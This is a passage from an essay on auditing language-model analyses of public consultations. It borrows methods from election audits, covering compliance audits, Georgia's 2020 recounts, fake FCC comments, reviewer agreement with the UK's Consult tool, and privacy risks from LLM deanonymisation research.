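Integrity also needs more than a rough check. In the same company's data, 294 of the 298 pages whose hashes changed between visits kept the same length, so comparing file sizes would have missed nearly every change. The company sells verification services and reported its own measurements, so the proportions may not be typical, but the two failures are easy to understand without them.

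Ghanem and Al-Bander want every record that supports an important conclusion to come with a declaration of its scope. It should state whether the software finished reading, which population the record came from, and what it leaves out and why. For the survey, the declaration might say:

- Completion: the software saved every answer in full, except for 12 attachments that it could not open.
- Population: the record covers everything that arrived by web form, email or post between 1 and 31 March.
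- Exclusions: staff left out 140 blank forms and 60 exact duplicates.

If a record does not declare its population, Ghanem and Al-Bander would let it support conclusions only about the part that someone observed. Declaring the population also discourages readers from treating 52% of participants as 52% of the public. The declaration could be false, so auditors still have to compare it with the submission list during the compliance audit.

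### Privacy

Publishing more of the record lets more people check it, but also makes it easier to work out who wrote what. Removing names may not help much. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its chatbot interviewer had conducted with people about their use of AI at work, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a publication and asked a language model with web search to find it. The model found the right work for six of them, and each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of these works were dissertations with a single author, which identified the interviewee. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports six successful matches among the scientists, though they may not be the same six.

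Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the chatbot had assured some participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so they might reasonably have expected more protection.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. They couldn't tell how many people they had missed, so they also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people. The rate would probably be lower for a typical survey, because Wen and Li chose people who had publicised themselves on Reddit, and an interview reveals more than a short answer does. But a sentence like "As the only vet on the island,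 I would want it to refuse" could be enough to identify someone.

Full publication is the easiest arrangement to check. Canada's government has published data from one of its consultations, and anyone with the text can repeat a count. However, employers or neighbours may recognise participants, and some people may write less frankly if they know that everyone can read their answers. Full publication is easiest to justify when participants have agreed to it after a clear warning that others may identify them.

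Another option is to publish redacted answers with a log that records every deletion, the reason for it and who made it. Readers can then follow most of the count, and auditors can compare a sample with the originals. But redacted answers can still identify people. Wen and Li masked names and similar details in a sample of the artificial interviews that at least one model could identify, and at least one model could still identify 85.3% of the sample. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but an organisation that did this would be publishing things participants never said. Redaction can also remove words that affect the label, and if software does the redacting, people must be able to detect its errors too.

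Under sealed access, the public sees the label table and the commitments, while a few auditors read the original answers in a secure place. This protects participants best, but everyone else has to trust the auditors. Benaloh and colleagues reduce the need for trust in elections by letting observers watch the audit and see the sampled ballots. They accept that if the sample casts doubt on the result, officials may have to expose every ballot. A survey organisation could include critics from both sides among its auditors, choose the sample with public dice rolls and let participants check their own labels. Sealed access seems the best of the three arrangements for answers given in confidence.

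The label table can also identify people if it lists all of each answer's themes together. With 30 themes there are more than a billion possible combinations. An employer could tell staff to mention four unrelated subjects and then look for that combination in the table. Benaloh and colleagues describe the same danger in elections. A sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, had 18 contests and more than 589,000 ways to fill them in, so a vote-buyer could ask for a recognisable pattern. They propose publishing the votes in each contest separately, in shuffled order and with a different salt for every entry. An organisation could do the same with themes. Anyone could still count how many answers mentioned privacy and how many mentioned trust, but only people with access to the sealed record could count how many mentioned both.

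## Compliance audits of the evidence trail

A compliance audit checks that a source record contains all of the genuine answers and nothing else, and it has to be done before anyone rereads those answers. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Stark and Wagner, 2012) proposes requiring election officials to carry out both a compliance audit and a risk-limiting audit. Officials would then either have strong evidence for the reported outcome or have to say that the evidence was not convincing.

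A recount can't replace a compliance audit. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) explains that audits of the count check only how people or machines interpreted and added up the votes, not whether officials guarded the ballots. People who reread the invented survey's answers can't tell that somebody deleted 401 others before the count. Appel and Stark call an audit of an unreliable record "security theater". At best, it can show whether counting errors changed the outcome according to that record.

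### What auditors check in an election

Appel and Stark begin with two checks on the number of ballots. The number that officials sent to a polling place should equal the number cast, spoiled or left unused, and the number cast shouldn't exceed the number of people who signed in. Auditors should count the physical paper, because the audit is meant to test whether the voting system's own figures are right.

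Next, auditors check eligibility, including the signatures on postal ballots. To check custody, they compare the numbers on ballot-box seals with the numbers staff recorded, read the custody logs and review surveillance video of the storeroom. They also confirm that at least two staff members accompanied the ballots whenever they were neither locked away nor under surveillance. Finally, they review the machines' event logs and any complaints from voters or poll workers.

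Auditors do most of a compliance audit after voting ends and before anyone draws a sample of ballots. Appel and Stark also want these checks in every recount. But staff have to create the evidence earlier, for example by writing down seal numbers, so that auditors can check it.

Under Benaloh and colleagues' definition, an election fails a compliance audit when there isn't strong evidence that officials followed the procedures that protect the ballots, even if auditors find no sign of wrongdoing. They would then declare no outcome and hold the election again. As they understand American law, however, many states treat a full hand count as legally correct even when officials know that somebody has compromised the paper records.

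### Georgia's three counts in 2020

Georgia counted its 2020 presidential votes by machine, then by hand in what the state called a risk-limiting audit, and then by machine again. Joe Biden led in all three counts and won by about 12,000 votes out of 5 million. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Secretary of State, said the hand count proved that the machines had counted accurately. Stark (2024) disagrees in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*. He finds no indication of widespread fraud, but argues that none of the counts could show who won, because Georgia had no trustworthy record of the votes.

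Most of his evidence comes from Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. During the hand count, teams wrote the tally for each batch on a paper sheet, and other workers typed the tallies into a database. The state published scans of 1,927 sheets from Fulton, but its database had only 1,916 rows for the county. Stark identified 11 sheets that seemed to be missing from the database, with 1,582 votes for Donald Trump and 2,288 for Biden. Three of them match rows filed under other batch names, so workers may have mislabelled those sheets rather than omitted them, though Stark thinks they are separate batches. Including all 11 would have increased Biden's lead by 706 votes. Apparently nobody had compared the number of sheets with the number of rows, though anyone could have found the discrepancy that way.

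In the machine recount, Fulton counted some ballots more than once. Two batches scanned about five minutes apart began with the same 214 ballots in the same order. Some had write-in votes for people such as Willie Nelson and Alexander Hamilton, which made a coincidence very unlikely. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over Georgia's voting machines listed 2,871 ballots that they said the recount had counted two or three times. Stark checked a random sample of 100 of the 916 hand-marked ballots on the list and confirmed 98.

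Fulton County's two machine counts differed by only 851 records out of about 528,000, but the ballots in them may have differed much more. AJC's *The FBI's investigation of Fulton records is a trip down memory lane* (2026) describes an analysis by Philip Davis, a data expert. According to Davis, the recount included nearly 4,000 ballots twice, added more than 1,500 that weren't in the first count and left out about 6,000 that were. If he is right, errors involving more than 11,000 ballots almost cancelled out, so most of them didn't show in the totals.

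Stark traces these problems to poor accounting. Fulton had no ballot inventory independent of the voting system, and Stark thinks basic checks comparing the number of ballots with the electronic records would have exposed the errors. Most of the state's voters had also used ballot-marking devices, so even a perfect inventory would have left doubts about whether the paper showed their choices.

State officials have a more favourable view of the counts. Raffensperger attributed the differences between the hand count and the first machine count to human error, and cited a study in which hand counters made errors of up to 2%. Stark replies that this can't explain one Fulton precinct, where Trump received 193 election-day votes in the first count, 243 in the hand count and 162 in the recount. AJC reports that state investigators also blamed human error for the hand-count problems and found that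 these didn't change the outcome. Officials confirmed that Fulton had probably scanned more than 3,000 ballots twice in the recount, and the State Election Board reprimanded the county in 2024. But the officials couldn't say whether those votes had counted twice. Stark has better evidence on this point, because he found the duplicates in the electronic records that produced the county's totals.

None of this suggests that Trump won. *Skeptics of 2020 election look for answers from FBI raid in Fulton* (Niesse, 2026) reports no evidence that he did, and Stark accuses Raffensperger of confusing weak evidence for a result with strong evidence against it. Biden probably did win, since the documented errors in Fulton were smaller than his statewide lead and went in both directions. But Raffensperger claimed more than the counts could prove, because three counts of the same set of paper ballots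 can agree on a winner even if some ballots are missing from the set or don't belong in it.

The dispute continues. In January 2026 the FBI seized more than 650 boxes of ballots from Fulton County. According to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026), a judge ruled in November that the county must give the State Election Board a digital copy of the seized records. Another count of the paper could settle how many ballots the recount counted twice, but it couldn't establish that the boxes contain exactly what voters cast in 2020, because nobody made a reliable inventory at the time.

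### Five checks for public input

An organisation that asks the public for written answers could adapt the election checks. Suppose the invented survey's submission list has 10,500 entries, although the model labelled only 10,000 answers. Auditors could proceed as follows:

1. Match the submission list with the source record, one entry at a time.
2. Account for every submission that staff or software left out of the count.
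3. Test whether the participants were eligible and whether they really sent the answers.
4. Inspect the custody and access logs.
5. Confirm that the codebook and prompts are older than the count.

Auditors shouldn't rely on totals for the first check, because lost and repeated answers can cancel out, as lost and repeated ballots seem to have done in Fulton's two machine counts.

The second check covers filters and the removal of duplicates. Suppose staff excluded 140 blank forms and 60 duplicates. Together with the 10,000 labelled answers, these account for 10,200 of the 10,500 entries, so 300 entries are missing. Auditors should also read the excluded items, or a random sample if there are many, to see whether staff followed a written rule. Duplicates need particular care because software that removes repeated text correctly counts someone who clicked "submit" twice as one participant, but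 would also count 500 people who sent the same campaign letter as one.

For custody, Advance Elections, Verified Voting, and the Election Law Program's *The Election Chain of Custody Blueprint* (2026) sets five minimum standards:

- Staff start a log when an item is created or arrives, and keep it without gaps.
- At least two people handle every item.
- Only people who need access have it, and each has their own login.
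- Anyone who signs a form has first checked the counts and seal numbers.
- Somebody other than the person who filled in a form reviews it.

These standards would also work for digital files. Two people could approve every export or deletion, for example, and auditors could compare the access log with a list of staff. If several people share an administrator account, the log can't show which of them changed a file. The software's own log may be incomplete, so the organisation should keep a copy where the people running the count cannot edit it.

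Auditors should also look for submissions that never reached the database. The *Blueprint* mentions a California county that discovered in 2026 that it had left ballots from its last election uncounted in a drop box. A consultation could easily miss submissions in the same way if they were sent to an email address that nobody monitors.

For the fifth check, the date on a file is weak evidence because anyone can change it. A hash the organisation published before the count is much better. Auditors could also ask the model's provider for usage records, which the organisation can't edit. If the organisation says it labelled 10,000 answers once, in batches of 50, the provider should have received about 200 requests. A few more could be retries after errors, but 2,000 would suggest the organisation ran the count ten times and may have chosen the result it liked best.

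### Fake participants

A record can pass the other four checks even if most of the opinions in it are fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, asked for comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million, and in 2021 New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for about 8.5 million, and a college student who supported net neutrality had submitted about 7.7 million under invented names.

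The commission could have stored all these comments perfectly, and its submission list would have matched its source record. Auditors can find this kind of fraud only with evidence from outside the record, for example by asking people whether they sent the comments under their names. Searching for repeated text catches only careless fraud, because a language model can write thousands of comments that express the same view in different words.

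Suppose auditors of the invented survey contact 300 participants at random, and all of them confirm that they sent their answers. If 1% of the 10,000 answers were fake, a sample of 300 would contain no fakes only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditors could therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 100 answers were fake.

Many people don't reply to such messages. If 30 of the 300 failed to respond, the auditors couldn't rule out that about 1,000 of the 10,000 answers were fake, which is far more than support's lead of 400. It would be better to verify people when they submit, perhaps by asking them to click a link in an email, though this proves only that someone controls an email address, and one person can have hundreds. A consultation that people have more reason to manipulate might need to post a single-use code to each eligible household or person.

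### Phantoms and zombies

Auditors won't always find the record they are looking for. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2018) explains how to audit an election when the list of ballots may be wrong. Suppose an auditor draws the random number 17,256, which the list identifies as the 142nd ballot in group 89, but finds only 140 ballots in that group. The missing ballot is a "phantom" because it is on the list but not in the group.

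Bañuelos and Stark's rule is to treat a ballot that auditors can't find as the worst possible ballot for the reported winner, called an "evil zombie". If auditors are only counting votes in the sample, the zombie is a vote for every loser. If they are comparing ballots with the machine's readings, it is a ballot that the machine counted for the winner although the voter chose a loser.

Suppose the list has the right total but puts some ballots in the wrong group. If it lists two ballots too few for one group, it must list two too many across the others, and the auditors will never draw the two missing ballots because no number on the list corresponds to them. The audit counts zombies in their place, which hurt the winner at least as much as the real ballots could. Errors in the list can therefore make the audit longer, but they can't raise the chance of accepting a wrong outcome above the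 risk limit.

If the list is too short, auditors add an imaginary group for the missing ballots and treat every draw from it as a zombie. They need only an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, not the exact number missing. The number of people who signed in at the polls could provide this limit. Without a reasonable limit, Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could help. If the list has more ballots than voters cast, they advise officials to investigate possible fraud and admit that they have no statistical remedy.

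A cruder approach is to give every missing ballot to the loser and see whether the winner is still ahead. Bañuelos and Stark consider this safe but more cautious than a sampled audit needs to be, because auditors only have to penalise the missing ballots they draw. The cruder approach still suits a compliance audit well, because it requires no sample and immediately shows whether the gaps in the record could change the result.

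### The 5,200 to 4,800 example

The invented survey reported 5,200 answers in support of refusal and 4,800 opposed. Suppose the auditors find that 300 submissions are missing and that 150 of the counted answers came from ineligible people. Nobody can tell which 150, because staff have deleted the link between people and answers. In the worst case, all the missing answers opposed refusal and all the ineligible ones supported it.

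| What the auditors find | Worst-case count, support to oppose | Wrong labels that could not change the result |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 5,200 to 4,800 | up to 199 |
| 300 missing submissions | 5,200 to 5,100 | up to 49 |
| 150 ineligible answers | 5,050 to 4,800 | up to 124 |
| Both problems | 5,050 to 5,100 | none, because oppose is already ahead |

Neither problem alone could reverse the result, but together they could. Each missing or ineligible answer can reduce support's lead by one, so support is certain to stay ahead only if the two numbers total less than 400, and here they total 450.

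The last column shows how gaps in the record make the later recount harder. Each "oppose" answer that the model wrongly labelled "support" changes the lead by two, so with 300 submissions missing, 50 such errors could produce a tie.

Auditors should assume that all 300 missing participants were on the same side unless they have good evidence of what happened. If a server crashed at random, the missing participants would probably have split about 156 to 144, like everyone else. But a spam filter that blocked a phrase common among opponents could lose mostly "oppose" answers, and so could a dishonest member of staff.

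Such evidence could show that the result still holds. Suppose a backup shows that 78 of the ineligible answers supported refusal and 72 opposed it. Even with all 300 missing submissions counted as opposed, support would lead by 5,122 to 5,028. Or the auditors might recover some of the missing submissions from participants' emailed copies. If they found 26 that supported refusal, support would lead by 5,076 to 5,074, even under the worst-case assumptions about the rest.

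Under worst-case rules, someone who expected to lose could send several hundred dubious answers to make the result impossible to confirm. This is another reason to verify participants when they submit, while staff can still reject an answer without affecting anyone else's.

### Answers that someone could have altered

Auditors sometimes have every answer but find that some were left unguarded. The *Blueprint* shows that American courts disagree about what to do with ballots left unguarded. In 1912 Louisiana's Supreme Court refused to accept ballots that officials had left scattered around a courtroom, although nobody had proved tampering. Ten years later, Idaho's Supreme Court accepted ballot boxes that an election judge had kept for four months within reach of unauthorised people. In 2026 a Michigan court ruled that 37 uncounted ballots from the city of Hamtramck weren't invalid just because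 unauthorised people had entered the office where the ballots were.

Courts have to choose between protecting voters and protecting the count, but auditors can often avoid this choice by calculating the result in several ways. Suppose 300 postal answers to the survey spent a week in an unlocked office, and the model labelled 190 of them "support" and 110 "oppose". If the auditors accept these answers, support leads by 400. If they exclude them, support still leads by 320 (5,010 to 4,690).

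In the worst case, someone replaced 190 "oppose" answers with "support" answers, which would change the margin more than excluding the answers does. The true count would then be 5,010 to 4,990. Support would still win, so the auditors can report the breach without deciding whether anyone tampered with the answers.

### What auditors should report

A simple pass or fail would hide too much of this, so auditors could choose from three verdicts on the record:

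- **Confirmed:** the record is complete and intact, and people can now reread the answers to test the reported lead.
- **Confirmable within stated limits:** the record has gaps, but they can't reverse the outcome on their own. The auditors state the worst-case lead, and the recount must test the labels against that lead instead of the reported one.
- **Not confirmable:** the gaps could reverse the outcome, or the auditors can't tell how large they are.

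If 300 submissions were missing and there were no other problems, the survey's result would be confirmable within limits, because support would still lead by 100 in the worst case. If 150 answers were also ineligible, the result would not be confirmable. On Stark's account, Georgia's result would not be confirmable either, because without a reliable inventory nobody could put a limit on the number of missing or extra ballots.

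An outcome that auditors call "not confirmable" may still be right, and their report should say so, since the losing side may claim otherwise. They can also report that, with both problems, the true share in support could be anywhere from 49.8% to 54.2%, depending on which side the missing and ineligible answers were on. The organisation could publish that range as a finding about opinion if people had checked the labels. But it promised to adopt the majority position, and the record doesn't show which position that is. To find out, the organisation would have to recover more of the missing submissions, identify the ineligible answers or ask everyone again.

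## Recounting by people and correcting the result

Once auditors have confirmed that the record is complete, people can reread it to check whether the model got the result right. In an election, a careful hand count of trustworthy paper ballots establishes the correct result, and Appel and Stark say it should replace the machine's if the two differ. In a survey with written answers, readers applying the codebook would have to establish the correct result, although they will often disagree with each other.

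### How often people agreed with Consult

DSIT measured this for Consult in a test it finished in November 2024. Two policy advisers who had worked on a past consultation each read 200 responses to each of three questions. They marked whether each response answered the question, whether it was for or against the proposal, and which themes it contained. A senior adviser then gave what they felt were the correct answers, and DSIT scored both advisers and Consult against those.

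Consult agreed with the senior adviser about 95% of the time on relevance and 85% of the time on whether a response was for or against. DSIT called both results comparable to the advisers' but published no figures for the advisers. On themes, Consult agreed with the senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. Partial matches did not count, so finding two of a response's three themes scored nothing.

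The two advisers agreed on themes only 62% of the time. If DSIT had taken one of them as the reference, the other would have scored 62%, which is what Consult scored against the senior adviser. The advisers' advantage over Consult may therefore depend partly on whose answers DSIT treated as correct.

The advisers also made simpler mistakes in 29 of 1,200 cases (2.4%), where they skipped all or part of a response, put a label in the wrong place or misapplied the instructions. That is slightly more than the share of wrong labels that could reverse the result of the invented survey about AI refusals. These mistakes probably wouldn't all favour one side, but a recount by one tired person is still a weak standard.

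### Why the direction of the errors matters

Suppose the model reported 5,200 answers in the survey as supporting refusal and 4,800 as opposing it, and a reader disagrees with 15% of its labels. If an auditor draws 150 answers at random, about 22 will be mismatches, and the chance of finding none is about one in 39 billion. An audit that rejects the result at any mismatch would therefore almost certainly reject the result even if it were correct.

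What matters is which way the mismatches go. If the reader is right every time, 15% of 10,000 is 1,500 wrong labels, and the model is 85% accurate in every row of this table:

| Wrongly labelled support | Wrongly labelled oppose | True count, support to oppose | Real majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 850 | 5,400 to 4,600 | Support |
| 750 | 750 | 5,200 to 4,800 | Support |
| 850 | 650 | 5,000 to 5,000 | Tie |
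| 851 | 649 | 4,998 to 5,002 | Oppose |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,700 to 5,300 | Oppose |

The result reverses if at least 851 of the errors wrongly record support and at most 649 wrongly record opposition, a split of about 57 to 43. If each error were equally likely to favour either side, a split that lopsided would happen about once in 10 million surveys. Random inconsistency is therefore very unlikely to change the winner at this margin, but a fairly modest lean towards support is enough to do so.

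DSIT did not publish how often Consult counted an answer as for when people counted it as against, or the reverse, so nobody can tell from the 85% figure whether Consult would identify the majority correctly in a close consultation. DSIT did report that Consult accepted more answers as relevant than people did, and preferred this because discarding a relevant answer is a worse mistake than keeping an irrelevant one.

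### A ranking that changed in Scotland

A lean of this kind changed the order of the top two themes on one question in a real consultation, on non-surgical cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Consult found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277 (the Incubator for AI published letters in place of the themes' names). Six experts from the Scottish Government divided the responses among themselves and corrected the labels. They removed A from 84 responses and added it to 16, and removed B from 18 and added it to 70. B then came first, with 329 responses to A's 250.

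The Incubator for AI described the effect of the experts' changes on the rankings as negligible. That was fair by its own measure, since no theme on this question moved more than one place, and an official who wanted a general picture of opinion would have lost little. But if the experts were right, a report that A was the most common theme would have been wrong. A led by 41 before the experts made 188 changes to the two themes, and it would have kept that lead if the changes had been evenly balanced.

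### When a disagreement is not an error

These calculations assume that the reader is right whenever the reader and the model disagree. The Incubator for AI made the same assumption when it scored Consult on the benefits consultation, and admitted in a footnote that nothing makes the reviewer's label "correct".

Some of the Scottish reviewers' corrections were doubtful. They used the label "Other", for themes missing from the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Consult was partly at fault, because some important themes were missing from the list. But the reviewers told the Incubator for AI that they had sometimes chosen "Other" because they had overlooked a theme already on the list or wanted somewhere to put negative comments.

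In other cases, labels differ even though nobody has made a mistake. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, discuss the labelling of conversations between tutors and students, where one experienced teacher may call a hint good support while another says the tutor gave away the answer, and both can defend their view. They therefore want researchers to use disagreement to find unclear definitions, instead of treating agreement above some threshold as proof that the labels are good.

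They also warn that readers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If everyone measures students' engagement by counting raised hands, they will agree but miss every quiet student who is paying attention. In the survey, all the readers might label "It should warn me, then do what I asked" as support because they share the organisation's idea of what refusal means. A ballot audit guarantees that it won't overturn a correct outcome. A recount of prose can offer the same guarantee only if the organisation first defines the correct outcome as the one that readers reach under a stated procedure.

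### Results that depend on the model

Running a different model may not avoid these arguments, because the choice of model and prompt can also change the conclusion. From the results of Reiter and colleagues' experiment, one researcher could have reported that most of the tweets were hate speech and another that about one in seven was, even though both had used the same definitions.

If survey results varied around 52% across reasonable task designs as much as results for offensive tweets did, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, a little over a third of the designs would produce a majority for "oppose". The actual share of such designs could be much lower, because judgments of whether someone supports refusal may vary less with task design than judgments of whether a tweet is offensive.

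A second model's total also needs checking. Readers should test the label table that the organisation published against a rule applied without any model's help.

### Reading without the model's answer

Readers who can see the model's label may accept it on answers they would otherwise have labeled differently. Thomas and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, and of circular validation, in which people judge a model against labels that the model helped to produce.

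Reviewers in the benefits consultation worked with Consult's themes already ticked. The 65% agreement between reviewers came from an opening phase, in which two people separately checked each of 17,000 responses. In a later phase, reviewers checked another 70,738 responses, one reviewer per response, and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of them. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

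The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases, so the reviewers weren't doing the same task in both. A reviewer who saved the page without thinking also counted as agreeing with Consult. Most reviewers do seem to have read the responses, since they spent longer on longer ones and made changes even to many that they finished within five seconds. It is therefore unlikely that they approved everything without checking, but Consult's output could still have influenced them on borderline answers, which decide a close result.

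The same evaluation has a stranger result, from responses sent through a campaign website. The Incubator for AI scored agreement from 0 to 1, with partial credit, so Consult would get 0.67 if it found one of the two themes a reviewer chose. Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Better-worded themes could explain some of this jump, and so could reviewers coming to trust the themes Consult had ticked. The Incubator for AI called the findings encouraging and did not explain the jump.

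Some measures can also inflate agreement in less obvious ways. In the water review, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* also reports that Consult exactly matched at least one reviewer on 83%, but that measure allows more than one chance of a match.

A nudge could leave the survey with the wrong result. Suppose the model labelled 300 oppose answers as support and made no other mistakes, so the true count is 4,900 support to 5,100 oppose. Readers who check all 10,000 labels on screen need to catch at least 201 of the 300 errors to put oppose ahead. If they catch half, they will announce 5,050 to 4,950 for support, and the organisation will be able to say that people checked every answer.

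The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (2025) reports the two kinds of checking separately. The department and the Alan Turing Institute compared the tool's analysis with people's under a blind design. In a live pilot, reviewers could see and amend the tool's work. Only blind checking can serve as a recount. Reviewing labels on screen is quicker and may well improve them, but the result is still a first count that needs its own check.

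Blind readers also shouldn't be able to guess the model's label. If an auditor gives them only answers that the model labelled support, they will soon work that out, so the auditor should mix answers from both sides in random order. The readers shouldn't see one another's labels either.

### A fixed codebook and a rule for disputes

Appel and Stark want officials to publish rules for interpreting marks on ballots before anyone has to apply them. Some marks are ambiguous, as when a voter fills in an oval, crosses it out and fills in another, or writes in the name of a candidate who is already listed. A rule published in advance can settle how to read these ballots and prevent people from choosing the reading that helps their own candidate.

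The survey's codebook should settle common difficult answers in the same way. It might say that "warn me, then do it" counts as oppose because the AI system still carries out the request, and that "only if someone could die" counts as support because the question asks whether it should *ever* refuse. The best way to find such cases is to have people try the codebook on a few hundred answers before it is final. In Scotland, reviewers couldn't edit the themes after sign-off, which made them anxious to get every theme perfect. The Incubator for AI has since suggested mapping a small sample of answers during sign-off.

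If readers meet a new kind of answer during the recount, they should record it as unclear and carry on. Changing a definition at that point could by itself move 201 answers to a different category. If the definition is wrong, the organisation should correct it openly and have people relabel every answer, including the ones they have finished.

The organisation also has to decide beforehand what happens when two readers disagree. Suppose they agree on 8,500 answers, with 4,300 in support and 4,200 opposed, and disagree on the other 1,500. If the organisation leaves out the disputed answers, support wins by 100. If it sends them to a third reader, who puts 690 in support and 810 opposed, opposition wins by 5,010 to 4,990. Both rules are reasonable, but choosing between them after seeing the labels would let the organisation decide which side wins.

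Many researchers have the readers discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. Thomas and colleagues object that this can force agreement on ambiguous answers and delete the evidence of ambiguity. A senior reader may also win most of the discussions. The readers' original labels should stay in the record so others can see how much of the result came from settling disputes.

### How many answers people have to read

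Reader disagreement makes sampling much less attractive than it is in elections. Appel and Stark give a rule of thumb for audits that compare individual ballots with the machine's readings of them. With a 5% risk limit, the number of ballots to inspect is about 7 divided by the margin, which is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots. Support's lead is 4%, so the rule gives 7 / 0.04 = 175. But the rule assumes that the auditors find no errors.

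If 15% of labels are mismatched, split evenly between the two directions, the auditor has to show that errors in one direction outnumber those in the other by less than 2% of all the answers. By a standard approximation, the auditor would need a random sample of about 2,400 answers, nearly a quarter of the survey, to have a nine-in-ten chance of confirming a correct result at the same risk limit.

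At that point the organisation might as well consider reading every response. The human labelling in DSIT's test took six hours, or 18 to 36 seconds a response, depending on whether the six hours covered both advisers or only one. At that speed, reading 10,000 answers once would take 50 to 100 hours, and having two people read them all would take twice that. This is manageable for an organisation about to set a policy for an AI system used by millions of people. For a consultation with 100,000 long responses and a wide margin, a sample would make more sense.

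Departments seem to be moving towards reading fewer responses. The UK government announced in May 2025 that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response individually, though they would still use a dashboard to see how it had sorted them. A dashboard helps officials find interesting answers, but the answers they choose to read aren't a random sample, so they could easily miss a bias in the sorting. Small consultations may lose little by having officials read every response. The Incubator for AI found that officials who used its software on 800 responses about digital inclusion still had to read all of them to write their report.

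### Proving an error and proving a correct result

Appel and Stark add two standards to software independence. Contestability lets someone who sees that software has changed the outcome prove it, and defensibility lets officials prove that a correct outcome is correct.

The survey can be more contestable than a ballot-marking device. A participant who holds the number, text and salt for their answer can prove that the organisation received "It should never refuse" and, if the label table is public, that the model labelled it "support".

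But even 201 wrong labels don't necessarily make the outcome wrong. If the model made 750 errors in each direction, the errors would cancel out. Campaigners for oppose could still publish 201 real answers that the model had wrongly counted as support, and seem to have proved that they won. They would have no reason to look for the 750 errors in their favour. Only a full recount or a random sample can distinguish this case from a real reversal.

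A contestable pipeline therefore has to let critics start a recount that they don't control. For example, the organisation could promise a recount whenever 50 participants prove that their labels are wrong, or hold one automatically whenever the lead is under 5%. An automatic recount is probably better, because participants can check only their own labels and most won't check them.

Defensibility requires the organisation to show its work. Appel and Stark think the public must be able to verify that an audit didn't stop too early, which takes more than watching it. For the survey, this means publishing the codebook, the sampling method, the stopping rule and every reader's labels. If the answers are private, people the critics trust would have to read them.

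Even an honest organisation cannot always achieve defensibility. If the lead is 20 answers and readers dispute 1,500, the organisation will not convince the losing side, however open it is.

### From finding errors to correcting the result

Correcting only the labels that people checked doesn't correct the result. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 of the 10,000 answers and finds 90 wrongly labelled support and 60 wrongly labelled oppose. If staff correct those 150 labels and publish the new total, support still leads by 5,170 to 4,830. But the sample suggests that about 900 of the 10,000 answers are wrongly labelled support and 600 wrongly labelled oppose, in which case oppose would lead by 5,100 to 4,900. The sample is too small to establish this, so the right response is a full recount.

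Rereading only the labels that look worst is also risky. On the Scottish question, theme A accounted for more than half of all the removals, and the Incubator for AI reasonably hopes to detect such problem themes early. However, someone who rereads only the responses labelled A can remove wrong A labels but can't find the responses where the model missed A. In the survey, suppose the count of 5,200 to 4,800 is correct because 750 errors on each side cancel out. If people reread only the answers labelled support, they will move 750 of them to oppose and announce the wrong winner, with a count of 4,450 to 5,550, even though each correction was right.

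Engineers may instead find the fault, rewrite the prompt and run the model again. This can save a lot of reading when the record is large, but the new labels also come from software, so people have to test them with a fresh random sample. Otherwise the engineers could have adjusted the prompt until the model correctly labeled the answers the auditors had already read.

A full recount under the fixed rules can replace the model's count altogether, and this is what makes strong software independence possible. The pipeline qualifies if these conditions hold:

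- The organisation still has a source record that has passed a compliance audit, so nobody needs to ask the participants again.
- People can read all of it, in its original languages, at a cost that somebody will actually pay.
- The codebook and the rule for disputes existed before the count and lead to a result.
- The organisation has promised to accept the recount, and can still change what it did on the strength of the first count.

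Appel and Stark insist that an audit either finish before officials certify the result or be able to change it afterwards. If a company has already trained its AI system to refuse some lawful requests because the published count showed majority support, and a recount then finds a majority opposed, correcting the published result would not change the system. The company would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, so it would be wiser to finish the recount before training begins.

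A pipeline that fails one of these conditions may still be weakly software-independent. For instance, if the organisation had kept only a random 2,000 of the original answers, readers could find strong evidence that the labels leaned towards support. But they could only estimate the true count, so in a close survey the organisation would have to ask everyone again.

When a result is very close, two competent teams of readers could each follow the rules and find different winners, even if the organisation has kept everything. The organisation could reduce this problem by declaring "no clear majority" whenever the lead is smaller than a figure set in advance, such as 200. Two teams could still disagree about whether a lead was 199 or 201, but they would be disagreeing about whether there was a clear majority rather than about which side had won.

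## How existing systems measure against the standard

Canada's government gave outsiders an unusually good chance to check language models' account of public opinion. In October 2025 it asked people what its next AI strategy should say, had four language models sort the answers, and later put the answers online. At least three outsiders have compared the official summary with the material behind it, and all three found fault, though it is less clear whether any of them found an actual error.

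### What Canada published

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) ran the consultation for 30 days. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions on subjects such as research, education and public trust. A task force of 28 experts also sent in 32 reports.

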